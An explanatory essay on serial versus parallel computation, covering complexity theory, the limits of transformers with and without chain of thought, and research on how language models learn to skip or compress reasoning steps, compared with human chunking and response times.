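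| Searchless network | 10 million games, 530 million positions | 24 years of Stockfish's time, plus training | about 30, one for each legal move |

AlphaZero used learned judgement in place of speed during a game, but acquiring that judgement took a great deal of speed. It played 44 million games in nine hours because thousands of chips could play separate games in parallel. A person playing one game an hour without sleeping would need about 5,000 years to play that many. A chess machine can therefore use computing speed to learn shortcuts, as long as the rules of the game determine who won.

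People learn their shortcuts from far less experience. The searchless network trained on about 150 times as many positions as the grandmaster in the table, and still made tactical mistakes that a short search would have prevented. The comparison somewhat overstates how efficiently the grandmaster learned, because AlphaZero had to discover everything from the rules, while a human player learns from books and coaches that pass on lessons from millions of earlier games.

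## Which problems have no shortcut

A chess player with learned judgement can often find a good move with little calculation, which can make up for slow search. Some problems seem to have no such shortcut. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation a problem needs, distinguishes problems whose steps a solver can rearrange to run in parallel from problems whose steps apparently have to follow one another. When steps have to follow one another, doing each step faster may be the only thing that helps much.

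### A thousand shuffles and a thousand rows

Suppose someone writes down 1,024 shuffles of five cards, such as "swap the top two cards" or "move the top card to the bottom", and asks for the final order. Carrying them out one by one takes 1,024 steps. But two shuffles in a row amount to one shuffle, so 512 helpers can each combine a neighbouring pair at the same time, leaving 512 shuffles. The next round leaves 256, and after ten rounds only one remains. The helpers can group the shuffles however they like, as long as they keep them in order. The total work is about the same, but the serial depth falls from 1,024 to 10.

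This works because a combined shuffle is no more complicated than a single one. Five cards have only 120 possible orders, so any number of shuffles has the same effect as one of 120 rearrangements.

Rule 110 is harder to compress. It is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that produces a new row beneath it by a fixed rule. Each cell is black or white. A white cell takes the colour of the cell to its right, and a black cell stays black unless both its neighbours are black. Starting from a single black cell, with 1 for black, the first six rows are:

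```
000001
000011
000111
001101
011111
110001
```

A solver can combine steps here too, but the table it needs grows exponentially with the number of rows it skips. The colour of a cell ten rows down depends on 21 cells in the current row, so a table for jumping ten rows at a time needs an entry for each of the 2^21 possible patterns, about two million. With that table, the solver can cover 1,024 rows in 103 jumps. Jumping 20 rows at a time takes 2^41 entries, about two trillion, and jumping all 1,024 rows at once takes 2^2049, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

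Nobody knows a general method that does much better. Rule 110 can carry out any computation if given the right starting row, so a fast general method for it would speed up many other calculations. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues conclude that a solver has to simulate every row in sequence. That is a little too strong, since the lookup table skips rows. The claim that no much better shortcut exists also depends on an unproven assumption.

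### Proofs and assumptions

Complexity theorists usually study parallel computation with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so it measures serial depth. Theorists let the number of gates grow only polynomially, for example as the square or cube of the input length n, because an exponentially large circuit could store every answer. Threshold circuits also contain majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

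| Class | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | problems that threshold circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input | whether a light is on after a list of "flip" and "leave" instructions |
| TC (also called NC) | problems that parallelize well: the depth may grow, but only as a power of log n | the final order after a list of five-card shuffles |
| P | problems that a serial computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps | the colour of a cell in Rule 110 after n rows |

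The light switch is in TC0 because only the number of flips matters, and majority gates can count them in parallel. By contrast, P-complete problems are the hardest in P to parallelize. Every problem in P can be translated into any of them, so if one P-complete problem parallelized well, all of P would. The standard example is the circuit value problem, in which the solver gets a diagram of logic gates and their inputs and must find the output. The solver can easily work through the gates in order, but has no obvious way to skip any.

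TC0 lies inside TC, and TC lies inside P. Most theorists believe that each class is strictly larger than the one before, but nobody has proved this, so the shuffles might have an undiscovered fixed-depth solution. Theorists also can't rule out small fixed-depth threshold circuits even for NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in exponential time, if each input length may have its own circuit. *ACC0 Circuit Lower Bounds, Circuit-Analysis Algorithms*, an entry in a list of open problems, lists ruling out such circuits as the next barrier.

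AI models proved several related results in autumn 2026. In October, an OpenAI release included a proof that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) pointed out in *Podcast about the Topic* that the release left out the field's greatest open problems, including P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some answers are easy to check but hard to find. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic each proved the counterpart of this conjecture for arithmetic formulas, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* explains that this doesn't settle the original. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) describes another OpenAI proof, that a circuit for checking a list for duplicates must grow faster than the list. All previously known bounds of this kind grew only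 in proportion to the input. This proof bounds total work, however, and none of these results limits how far a solver can parallelize the problems in P.

Beliefs about which problems are hard can be wrong. For about half a century, theorists conjectured that finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes essentially n² steps. In October, as Aaronson reports, two researchers used an idea from an Anthropic model to do it in about n^1.9992. For a billion numbers, the lower exponent alone reduces the count by less than 2%, but it refutes the conjecture, which specified an exact rate. Refuting the belief that TC is smaller than P would take a much larger improvement. Someone would have to replace, say, a million dependent steps with a few hundred, and do something similar for every problem in P.

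### One forward pass, and a chain of them

Nearly all language models are transformers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every token a weighted average of information from the tokens before it. A threshold circuit can compute this average in a fixed depth because it can add a long list of numbers in parallel. A given transformer also has a fixed number of layers, so a longer input makes the computation wider but not deeper. A single forward pass can therefore solve only problems in TC0, if the model stores its numbers with limited precision. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought are consistent with this limit.

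If five-card shuffles are outside TC0, as most theorists believe, no transformer can track an unlimited number of them in one pass. This limit hardly matters for inputs of realistic length. Combining a million shuffles in pairs takes 20 rounds, and a large model has around 100 layers, so it can use several layers for each round. The limit matters much more for problems like Rule 110, where a thousand dependent steps fit into 100 layers only if each layer handles about ten of them.

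A chain of thought lifts the limit because each new token starts another pass through all the layers, and that pass can read the earlier results as text. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a serial computer, moves back and forth along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To work out the next step, the transformer adds up the moves so far to find the machine's position on the tape, then uses attention to look up the last symbol written there.

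What the model can solve depends on how the length of the chain grows with the length of the input, n:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC0 |
| about log n | only problems that need very little memory; no known problem where these tokens help |
| about n | anything that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, including the shuffles |
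| about n² | also whether a network of one-way streets has a route between two points |
| any polynomial in n | exactly the problems in P |

The positive results require a slight change to the usual transformer design. They also show only that suitable weights exist, and training might not find them. The chains can be very long. With a 1,000-token input, a chain of n² tokens is a million tokens long, which takes about five and a half hours to generate at 50 tokens a second and 22 minutes at 750.

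Whether the extra tokens in the table's first few rows add any power depends partly on the unproved separations. For chains at least as long as the input, *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that letting the chain grow slightly faster always makes more problems solvable. For example, some problems need more than about n tokens but no more than about n^1.01. However, each token adds total work as well as serial depth, and the proof builds on a theorem about total running time. It therefore leaves open whether many processors working in parallel could solve the same extra problems without taking longer.

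### The shortcuts transformers learn

Many shortcuts are still possible within the limits of a single pass. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies finite automata, which have a fixed set of states and move between them as they read each symbol. The light switch is an automaton with two states, and the deck of five cards is one with 120. A network could track an automaton through 100 symbols with one layer per symbol. The paper calls any method that needs far fewer layers a shortcut.

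"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proves that every automaton has a shortcut whose number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the number of symbols. The shortcut combines neighbouring steps in pairs, as the helpers did with the shuffles. Many automata also have a shortcut with a fixed number of layers. A theorem from 1965 shows that automata can be broken down into simpler parts, much as whole numbers can be broken down into primes. If the only parts are counters and memory cells that the input can overwrite, a fixed number of layers is enough. Shuffles of four cards meet this condition, but shuffles of five don't. Shuffles of five are believed to lie outside TC0, and if they do, they have no fixed-depth shortcut.

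To test whether ordinary training produces these shortcuts, Liu, Ash and colleagues trained small transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs reached over 99% accuracy on new sequences. The networks can't have memorized the answers, because they saw at most a million sequences, and even with only two symbols to choose from there are about 10^30 possible sequences. Training was unstable, however, and many of the other runs were less accurate.

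The learned shortcuts failed outside the range of the training data. In the light-switch task, each training instruction had a 50% chance of being a flip, so nearly every sequence of 100 instructions contained between 35 and 65 flips. Accuracy dropped when the test sequences had a different share of flips. According to the researchers, the network counts the flips and relies on having learned whether each familiar count is odd or even, but it has learned nothing about a count of 90. Accuracy also fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training.

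A recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and updates its state after each, made no mistakes on the same tests. A transformer trained to write down each state and to pay most attention to recent tokens also made none. Both take one serial step per symbol, but they apply the same small rule at every step, so a longer sequence only requires more repetitions. The shortcut is much faster and would be just as accurate if the network had learned it fully.

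### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu, Preechakul and colleagues use this theory to argue for more serial computation, a position they call the Serial Scaling Hypothesis. They call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside TC, and they propose four kinds: predicting cellular automata, predicting the motion of many interacting bodies, making a series of decisions, and answering mathematical questions.

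They classify the main types of model by whether their computation can run in parallel and whether they can solve inherently serial problems:

| Method | Runs in parallel | Can solve inherently serial problems |
|---|---|---|
| Simple feedforward network | yes | no |
| Transformer, one pass | yes | no |
| State-space model such as Mamba, one pass | yes | no |
| Recurrent network | no | yes |
| Network that repeats its layers | no | yes |
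| Chain of thought | no | yes |
| Diffusion model | no | no |

A transformer with 96 layers can read a text of any length in 96 serial steps. A recurrent network with 96 layers needs 96 steps for every token, because it can't process a token until it has finished the previous one. State-space models also carry a state from token to token, but they update it by a linear formula that a computer can evaluate for the whole text at once. This makes them as fast as transformers but leaves them with the same limit on serial steps.

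Diffusion models have the worst result in the table. They start from random noise and clean it up over many rounds, but running these rounds in sequence may not let them solve problems that need serial reasoning. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues prove that if a single round stays within TC0, even infinitely many rounds do too, provided the model is well trained and the range of possible answers doesn't become more complex as the problem grows. In one experiment they cite, a diffusion model predicted text about as well with 32 rounds as with 1,024.

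N can't fall much on inherently serial problems, so they want chips that have higher clock rates and move data less, and they cite Cerebras's wafer-sized chips as an example.

They acknowledge that their argument assumes, without proof, that TC is smaller than P, and that their results concern the worst case. The cases that come up in practice may be much easier. In Rule 110, for example, an all-white row stays white forever, so nobody needs to simulate it. Similarly, many interacting bodies can be arranged to carry out any computation, but a formula gives the position of one planet around its star at any future date if the pull of other bodies is small enough to ignore.

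An approximate answer may also need far fewer serial steps than an exact one. A chess program, for example, can stop searching and estimate which side is ahead. For problems harder than those in P, the number of possibilities usually grows so fast that the total work becomes the bottleneck before the number of serial steps does.

### How common such problems are

A small change to a set of "if–then" rules can turn a reasoning problem that parallelizes well into one that probably doesn't. When each rule has a single condition, "if A, then B" and "if B, then C" combine into "if A, then C", so a solver with enough helpers can collapse a chain of 1,024 rules into one in ten rounds.

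When rules can have two conditions, combining them can produce longer rules. For example, "if A and B, then C" and "if C and D, then E" combine into "if A, B and D, then E". Conditions accumulate as the solver combines more rules, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially, like the lookup table for Rule 110. Merrill and Sabharwal include this problem, called Horn-clause satisfiability, among the P-complete ones. Since people often draw conclusions from two facts at once, inherently serial problems also arise in ordinary reasoning.

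But a type of problem can be inherently serial even if most examples of it need only a few sequential steps. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues argue that school-level math word problems are probably inherently serial, because the solver has to calculate some quantities before others, as in the circuit value problem. This is reasonable for the general problem, but a typical word problem has only a handful of quantities. Even if each depends on the one before, the chain has far fewer steps than a large model has layers.

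Long tasks that require tracking changes are better candidates for problems with no shortcut. Keiblinger (2025), in *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*, tested models on short programs that can jump forward past some of their instructions, so a solver can't tell whether an instruction will run until it has worked out what happened before it. As the chains of dependent instructions got longer, the accuracy of transformers and Mamba models fell sharply. A single-layer recurrent network stayed accurate on much longer chains.

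Keiblinger argues that AI agents working on software face a similar difficulty. They see one screen at a time, and often only the changes to a file, so they have to work out the current state from a long history. He conjectures that models that process their input in parallel, such as transformers and Mamba, fail to track the state once the input exceeds a certain length. Recurrent networks don't have this limit, because their serial depth grows with the input. But he designed his tests to require serial tracking, so they don't measure how often real work requires it. A written chain of thought can store part of the state, as he acknowledges. An agent can also often avoid the problem by opening the file or listing the folder to see the current state.

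No one has measured what share of useful reasoning is inherently serial. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues call for benchmarks that separate serial from parallel problems, and for tests of real tasks that mix the two in different proportions. So far, the theory supports the claim that some reasoning needs long serial chains, but not that most of it does.

### People face the same limit

A mathematical limit on serial depth applies to any solver, including a brain. In *Memory makes computation universal, remember?*, Garrison (2024) argues that living things, like neural networks, compute mainly in parallel and can carry out long serial computations only by storing intermediate results. People do this in memory or on paper.

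Finding the colour of one cell after 1,024 rows of Rule 110 means working out about a million cells. A person working out one cell a second would need 12 days without sleep, while an ordinary processor handling a billion cells a second would finish in about a millisecond. Practice would help the person only a little. Someone who memorized as many patterns as the 300,000 chunks in Gobet and Simon's largest simulation of a chess player could jump eight rows at a time, which requires about 131,000 patterns, but the job would still take 36 hours. Jumping 16 rows at a time would require more than eight billion patterns.

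The speed view is right that time per step matters on problems like this, but these are not the problems where machines lag behind people. By the hundred-step rule, a brain performs about 100 sequential steps per second, while a language model writing 50 tokens a second performs about 10,000 sequential matrix multiplications. The machine therefore performs about a hundred times as many steps per second, though the comparison is rough because the steps are of different kinds.

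The theory also makes a lack of sequential steps a less likely explanation for some of machines' weaknesses. When a person recognises a face or sees what is wrong with a picture in under a second, the brain has used at most about 100 neural steps in sequence. A problem that people can solve this way can't require a long serial chain, at least in the cases they get right. If a language model fails at it, the likelier reason is that training hasn't given the model the right computation, and running the same model on a faster chip wouldn't correct the error.

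## How language models learn to skip steps

A person working out 226 − 68 on paper subtracts one column at a time. A language model can write the answer, 158, as a single token after one forward pass, because training has put shortcuts for arithmetic into its weights. Longer problems still need a written chain of thought, which researchers have found several ways to shorten. These methods reduce N, the number of tokens, much as practice reduces the number of steps a person takes. But people keep learning while they work, whereas a model's weights normally stay fixed after training.

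### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

The subtraction method taught in school is an algorithm, a fixed procedure that works for any two numbers. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for such a procedure inside four language models, mainly a version of Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. While the model processed "226 − 68 =", they replaced the activity of one component with its activity on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far this shifted the model's output towards the second problem's answer. The components with the largest effects accounted for 96% of the model's performance on arithmetic.

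A neuron in a language model is a number the network computes that is large when the input fits some pattern. The model computes the answer in the second half of its layers, where about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to produce it. Nikankin and colleagues recorded which arithmetic problems activated each of these neurons and found a recognisable pattern for 91% of them. One neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. Others respond to even numbers or to results that leave a particular remainder when divided by a given number.

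Each neuron only raises the scores of answers that fit its pattern, so no single neuron has to produce the answer. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, another those of results ending in 8, and a third those of results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 fits all three patterns. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", since each neuron's rule leaves out most of the information in the sum.

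To test whether the rules really produce the answers, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on sums that fit that type's pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, more than on other sums. Some accuracy remained, partly because the other rules still favoured the right answer. The model's ordinary mistakes came on sums that matched slightly more rules than the sums it got right, but those rules favoured the correct answer less strongly. All four models process a whole number as one token up to some limit (1,000 for Llama 3). A model that processes digits separately might learn something closer to the school method.

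Later studies found more organisation than the word "bag" suggests. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced two pathways for addition in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One estimates the size of the result, the other works out its last digit, and the model combines them to get the full answer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) tested Llama 3.1 on questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then turns 14 into February. It uses the same 28 neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Without these neurons, its accuracy on plain addition fell from 95% to 24%.

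Groups of these neurons work like dials of different sizes. A dial with two positions registers whether the sum is odd or even, and a dial with ten positions registers its last digit. Together the dials pick out one number. This is closer to a general method than to a set of unrelated rules, but Feucht and colleagues showed it only for addition in one model, and other models may add differently. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks trained from scratch on short additions can learn any of several strategies, depending partly on the training procedure.

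The way a problem is written affects how well the rules work. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave Llama 3 the same multiplications in three forms. It got 97% right as Python code, 75% as plain symbols and 65% as word problems, although it relied on many of the same neurons each time. When they copied the activity of these neurons from a problem the model got right into the same problem in a form it got wrong, they corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the model has one set of rules and that some wordings activate it poorly. But the copied activity came from a run that had already found the right answer, so the experiment is better evidence of where the model holds the answer than of why it made the error.

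### Training on shorter solutions

A model can shorten its chain of thought by learning to do two written steps as one. In *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, Llama 2 and Phi-3-mini, on complete solutions, each labelled with its number of steps. They then prompted the models to solve the same problems in one or two fewer steps, added the shorter solutions with correct answers to the complete ones, and trained the models again. After five rounds, they trained a final model on the mixture without step counts, leaving it to determine which steps to skip.

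One of the three tasks was algebra disguised with unfamiliar symbols, which the psychologists Blessing and Anderson used in 1996 to study how people learn to skip steps. The others were adding long numbers and working out which way someone faces after a series of turns. On these two tasks, the models didn't skip steps until the researchers added some shortened solutions of their own.

The table compares models trained only on complete solutions with those trained on the mixture. The hardest problems were well outside the training range. For instance, the models had trained on numbers of up to three digits, and the hardest test used numbers of four to seven digits.

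| Task | Steps per familiar problem (Llama 2) | Right on the hardest problems (Llama 2) | Right on the hardest problems (Phi-3-mini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised algebra | 3.2 → 2.4 | 8% → 8% | 4% → 11% |
| Adding long numbers | 2.9 → 1.5 | 0% → 5% | 5% → 15% |
| Following turns | 7.0 → 6.5 | 42% → 52% | 63% → 74% |

Accuracy on familiar problems stayed above 99%. Training for longer on complete solutions did not bring the same gains on the hardest problems. The complete solutions added one digit at a time, while the shortened ones often added several digits in one step, which psychologists would call a chunk. The model became more accurate at these larger steps with each round. Learning these chunks didn't give the models a general method, though, since they still failed at least 85% of the longest additions.

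### Moving the written steps inside the network

A model can also learn to answer without writing any steps. Deng, Prasad and colleagues introduced this idea in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), comparing such a model to a person who knows a concept so well that they go straight to the conclusion. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Deng, Choi and Shieber found a simpler training method, called stepwise internalization.

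To multiply 12 by 34, the model first learns to write the partial products 48 and 360 and then the answer, 408. It writes every number backwards, because that makes the carrying easier, so the intermediate text is "8 4 + 0 6 3". The researchers then delete this text from the training examples one token at a time, starting with the first, and train the model further after each deletion until only the question and the answer are left.

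GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with only 117 million parameters, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy without writing out the steps, which would take 246 tokens. It was 11 times as fast as the same model writing everything out. A copy trained only on questions and answers, without the steps, got 29% of four-digit multiplications right and none with seven or nine digits. The model therefore needed the written steps to learn the method, even though it could later multiply without them.

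Other problems were harder to internalize. On school-level word problems, a larger model, Mistral 7B, scored 68% with written steps, 51% after internalizing them and 38% when trained without them. GPT-2 Small also failed to internalize all the steps of eleven-digit multiplication. With only some of the steps removed, it still got over 70% right and ran four times as fast as with all the steps written out.

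The model still does the calculation internally. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, examined a two-layer network trained in this way to multiply four-digit numbers. Each digit of the answer depends on several products of single digits. The hundreds digit, for example, needs hundreds times units, tens times tens and units times hundreds, plus whatever carries over. The network's first layer picks out pairs of digits and stores information about their products at different positions in the text. The second layer collects the pairs it needs for the next digit of the answer.

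Stepwise internalization therefore turns serial steps into parallel ones. It suits multiplication because the partial products, unlike the steps of an inherently serial problem, don't depend on one another. The network still computes these products for every question, whereas an adult who has fully chunked 6 + 7 remembers that the answer is 13 without counting.

### A short code in place of words

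Many of the words in a written chain of thought make it readable but may do little to produce the answer. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) replaced the words with a code of 64 new tokens that initially had no meaning. They call this abstract chain of thought.

In the first stage of training, the model is given a question, a solution in words, a sequence of code tokens and the answer. When predicting the answer, it can use the question and the code tokens but not the words, so anything useful in the solution has to pass through the code tokens. The researchers then remove the words and train the model to produce the code tokens from the question alone. After three rounds of this, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates different sequences of code tokens and a second model grades the resulting answers.

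The table compares Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, with a copy trained to reason in words. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2025 is a harder mathematics contest with 30 problems. The token counts for MATH-500 include the reasoning and the final answer.

| Test | Accuracy in words | Tokens in words | Accuracy in code | Tokens in code | Reduction in tokens |
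|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.6% | 1,671 | 90.8% | 144 | 11.6 times |
| GPQA Diamond | 51.5% | 1,382 | 50.5% | 174 | 7.9 times |
| AIME 2025 | 25.6% | 9,343 | 24.4% | 3,438 | 2.7 times |

The gain on MATH-500 comes from more than the extra forward passes that the code tokens provide. When Ramji and colleagues used meaningless pause tokens instead, the model scored 78.6%, below its 82.4% before any training. Shuffling the code cut accuracy by almost eight points, so its order matters too. Stepwise internalization came close on the same test, with 88.6% and 169 tokens, but took 22 rounds of training.

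AIME is weaker evidence. The difference between 25.6% and 24.4% is less than one problem out of 30, and the model scored 23.3% before training. The researchers limited the code to 128 tokens, so more than 3,300 of the 3,438 tokens must have been ordinary text. On the hardest problems, the model apparently still did most of its reasoning in words. Nobody can read the code to check how the model reached its answer, which is a drawback that the accuracy figures don't measure.

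### Looking up a method

The other methods change the model's weights, but *Thinking with Reasoning Skills* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) leaves them unchanged and stores shortcuts as text. A model works through a large set of problems at length, and a second model condenses each attempt into a skill card. The card covers when a method applies, what to do, what to avoid, what to check and where the method may fail. Cards made from wrong attempts include advice on how to avoid the mistake. For each new problem, a search program finds the most relevant cards and puts them in the prompt.

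With 93,000 cards, ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8 Pro used 1,411 tokens per mathematics problem instead of 3,453, and its accuracy hardly changed (94.9% against 95.1%). OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B used 22% fewer tokens, and its accuracy stayed at 93.7%. But the standard prompts that came with the cards also included limits on length, which may explain some of the reduction. Doubao had a token limit, and GPT-OSS-120B had to keep each thinking step to five words. In a separate test of a newer Doubao model on 1,000 mathematics problems, the cards did not reduce token use.

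The programming results are easier to interpret because those prompts contained only the cards and the problem. With the cards, Google's Gemini 3 Flash used 15.5% fewer tokens and solved 71.7% of the problems, compared with 72.0% without them. GPT-OSS-120B used slightly more tokens with the cards, but its share of problems solved rose from 54.2% to 58.3%. Building the library also takes a lot of computation. If Gemini used as many tokens per source problem as per test problem, solving the 26,641 source problems took about 540 million tokens, and the library would have to be used on about 170,000 new problems to save that many.

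A small library of cards can lower accuracy. On 500 mathematics questions, GPT-OSS-120B got 90.6% right without cards, 85.2% with 2,500 cards and 91.2% with all 93,000. The search returns the closest card even when it is a poor match, and a card for the wrong method probably misleads the model, much as a familiar chess move can keep a player from finding a better one. When Zhao and colleagues tested five models on five mathematics contests, using cards from a different source, the cards raised accuracy in 13 of the 25 combinations and lowered the cost in 20.

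### What a model keeps after solving a problem

Like human chunking, all of these methods store something that saves steps later. The biggest difference is when the learning happens.

| Shortcut | What it stores | When learning happens | Whether it grows with use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human chunk | a pattern or a merged operation, in long-term memory | while the person works | yes |
| Narrow arithmetic rules | responses to patterns in numbers, in the weights | during the model's original training | no |
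| Training on shorter solutions | merged steps, in the weights | in extra rounds of training | only if developers run more rounds |
| Stepwise internalization | an unwritten version of the calculation, in the weights | in extra rounds of training | no |
| Abstract chain of thought | a code and the habit of using it, in the weights | in extra rounds of training | no |
| Skill cards | written advice, in a library outside the model | after a batch of solved problems | only if someone adds cards |

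A model with fixed weights gains nothing lasting from its own work. The children who practised on 20 matrix puzzles got much faster as they went. A language model that solves 20 such puzzles in separate conversations starts each one with the same weights, so it should need about as many tokens for the last as for the first. Within one conversation it can reread its earlier solutions, but it loses them afterwards unless other software saves them. Soar, by contrast, adds a rule whenever it resolves an impasse.

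Developers of AI agents now often add such software. In April 2026, Zhao and colleagues described skill libraries and stored experience as a mainstream way to build agents, and these systems reuse what they have stored without changing the model's weights. Such an agent learns from experience in that it accumulates notes. Reading a note adds little delay, but the model still has to write out the steps the note recommends and, unlike a person, doesn't get faster at them with practice.

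A model can store what it learns from experience in its weights, and in small experiments this takes little computing time. Liu and colleagues' five rounds of training took less than six hours on eight graphics chips. But their procedure needs the right answer to every problem so that it can discard shortened solutions that are wrong. A model in use often has no known answers to check against. If it learned from every answer it gave, it could make its mistakes permanent, like the simulated air traffic controller that learned to send every DC-10 to the short runway.

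### When fewer steps mean fewer mistakes

Skipping steps can make reasoning more reliable as well as faster. Suppose a solution is right only if all its N steps are right, and each step goes wrong with probability e, regardless of what happened in the others. Then

probability of a right answer = (1 − e)^N

With an error rate of 1% per step, 100 steps succeed 37% of the time and ten steps succeed 90% of the time.

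This assumes that a step replacing ten smaller ones is as reliable as each of them was, but it can be somewhat less reliable and still help. If each of the original hundred steps fails 1% of the time, ten large steps are more reliable overall as long as each fails less than 9.6% of the time. A model that hasn't been trained to skip steps can fail far more often than that. When Liu and colleagues first asked Llama 2 to leave one step out of its algebra, only 8% of its answers were right. By the end of the training rounds, over 90% of its shortened solutions were right.

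In practice, errors at different steps are correlated, because the same weights produce every step. If the model's rules are weak for a certain kind of sum, it will probably get that sum wrong each time it comes up, and awkward wording can cause errors throughout a problem. In the extreme case, every step fails in one problem out of 100 and no step fails in the other 99. The error rate per step is still 1%, but 99% of the solutions are right whether they take 100 steps or ten, so skipping steps doesn't improve accuracy.

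Errors can also be spread out in the least favourable way, with no two in the same solution. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant (2026), in *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models*, proposes a way of chaining learned rules that guarantees a minimum accuracy. In his example, rules that are each 90% accurate might give a conclusion that is at least 80% accurate, which is what two rules would give if their errors never coincided. By the same reasoning, ten steps with a 1% error rate each are all right at least 90% of the time, however the errors are related, but there is no such guarantee for 100 steps.

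The formula also leaves out error correction. If a model checks its work and repairs nine out of ten errors, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and a 100-step solution succeeds 90% of the time, as often as a ten-step solution without checks. Some tokens in a long chain of thought are such checks, and a method that rewards short solutions may remove them along with the unnecessary steps. Losing these checks could be one reason Mistral 7B became less accurate on word problems when its written steps disappeared, though the network may also have been unable to do all the calculations in a single pass.

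## How people and models compare on the same problems

Researchers can time a person solving a problem and count the tokens a model writes for the same problem. If people answer some kind of question in a moment and a model needs thousands of tokens, people probably have a shortcut that the model lacks. Wrong answers can also show which heuristics people and models use.

### Response times and token counts

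De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) made the best-known comparison in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. They gave people and reasoning models the same seven types of problem, then timed the people to the millisecond and counted the tokens in the models' chains of thought. Processing time would have been a poor measure for the models because it depends more on the hardware than on the model's effort, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*.

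One of the seven types comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, where a rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) compares people's response times with the token counts of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, on seven types of problem. Among problems of the same type, the correlation averaged 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. When the averages for each type were compared, the correlation was 0.97. Arithmetic took the least effort from both people and models, and ARC took the most.

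A correlation of 0.57 means that token counts account for about a third of the variation in people's times. The correlation of 0.97 is less impressive than it looks, because it rests on only seven points and averaging removes most of the noise. It doesn't seem to depend on ARC alone, since Hu and Wang left ARC out, used two other models and still found a correlation of about 0.89 across the remaining six types.

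Neither figure carries any information about absolute speed, because a correlation measures only whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Suppose a person and a model solve three problems:

| Problem | Person's time | Model's tokens | Model's time at 50 tokens a second | Model's time at 750 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 s | 200 | 4 s | 0.27 s |
| B | 8 s | 400 | 8 s | 0.53 s |
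| C | 20 s | 1,000 | 20 s | 1.33 s |

The model's token count has a correlation of exactly 1 with the person's time on both chips, though the model is as slow as the person on one chip and 15 times as fast on the other. This is because the token count measures only N, the number of steps, in the formula T = N × t. The correlation would be the same if the model had no shortcuts and took ten times as many steps on every problem. It falls only if the model has shortcuts for some problems and lacks them for others.

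### What a token count measures

In 2026, three critics responded to the study, and de Varda and colleagues answered each one. Hu and Wang summarise the exchange. Yueqing Hu was one of the critics.

Ivan Vankov and colleagues objected that models may write long chains whether or not a problem requires them. They found that changing GPT-OSS-120B's effort setting hardly affected its accuracy on five of six tasks, and that the model wrote long chains even for questions as simple as 2 + 2. De Varda and colleagues replied that chain length is linked to accuracy and increases with the features that make a problem hard. They argued that a trivial question shows only the minimum length.

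Models often keep writing after they have settled on an answer, according to *Reasoning Theater*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire. The paper used probes, small programs that read a model's likely answer from its internal activity, to detect when the model had settled. Stopping it at that point saved up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. How often models kept writing depended on the difficulty of the task, so token counts overstate the necessary steps by more on some tasks than on others.

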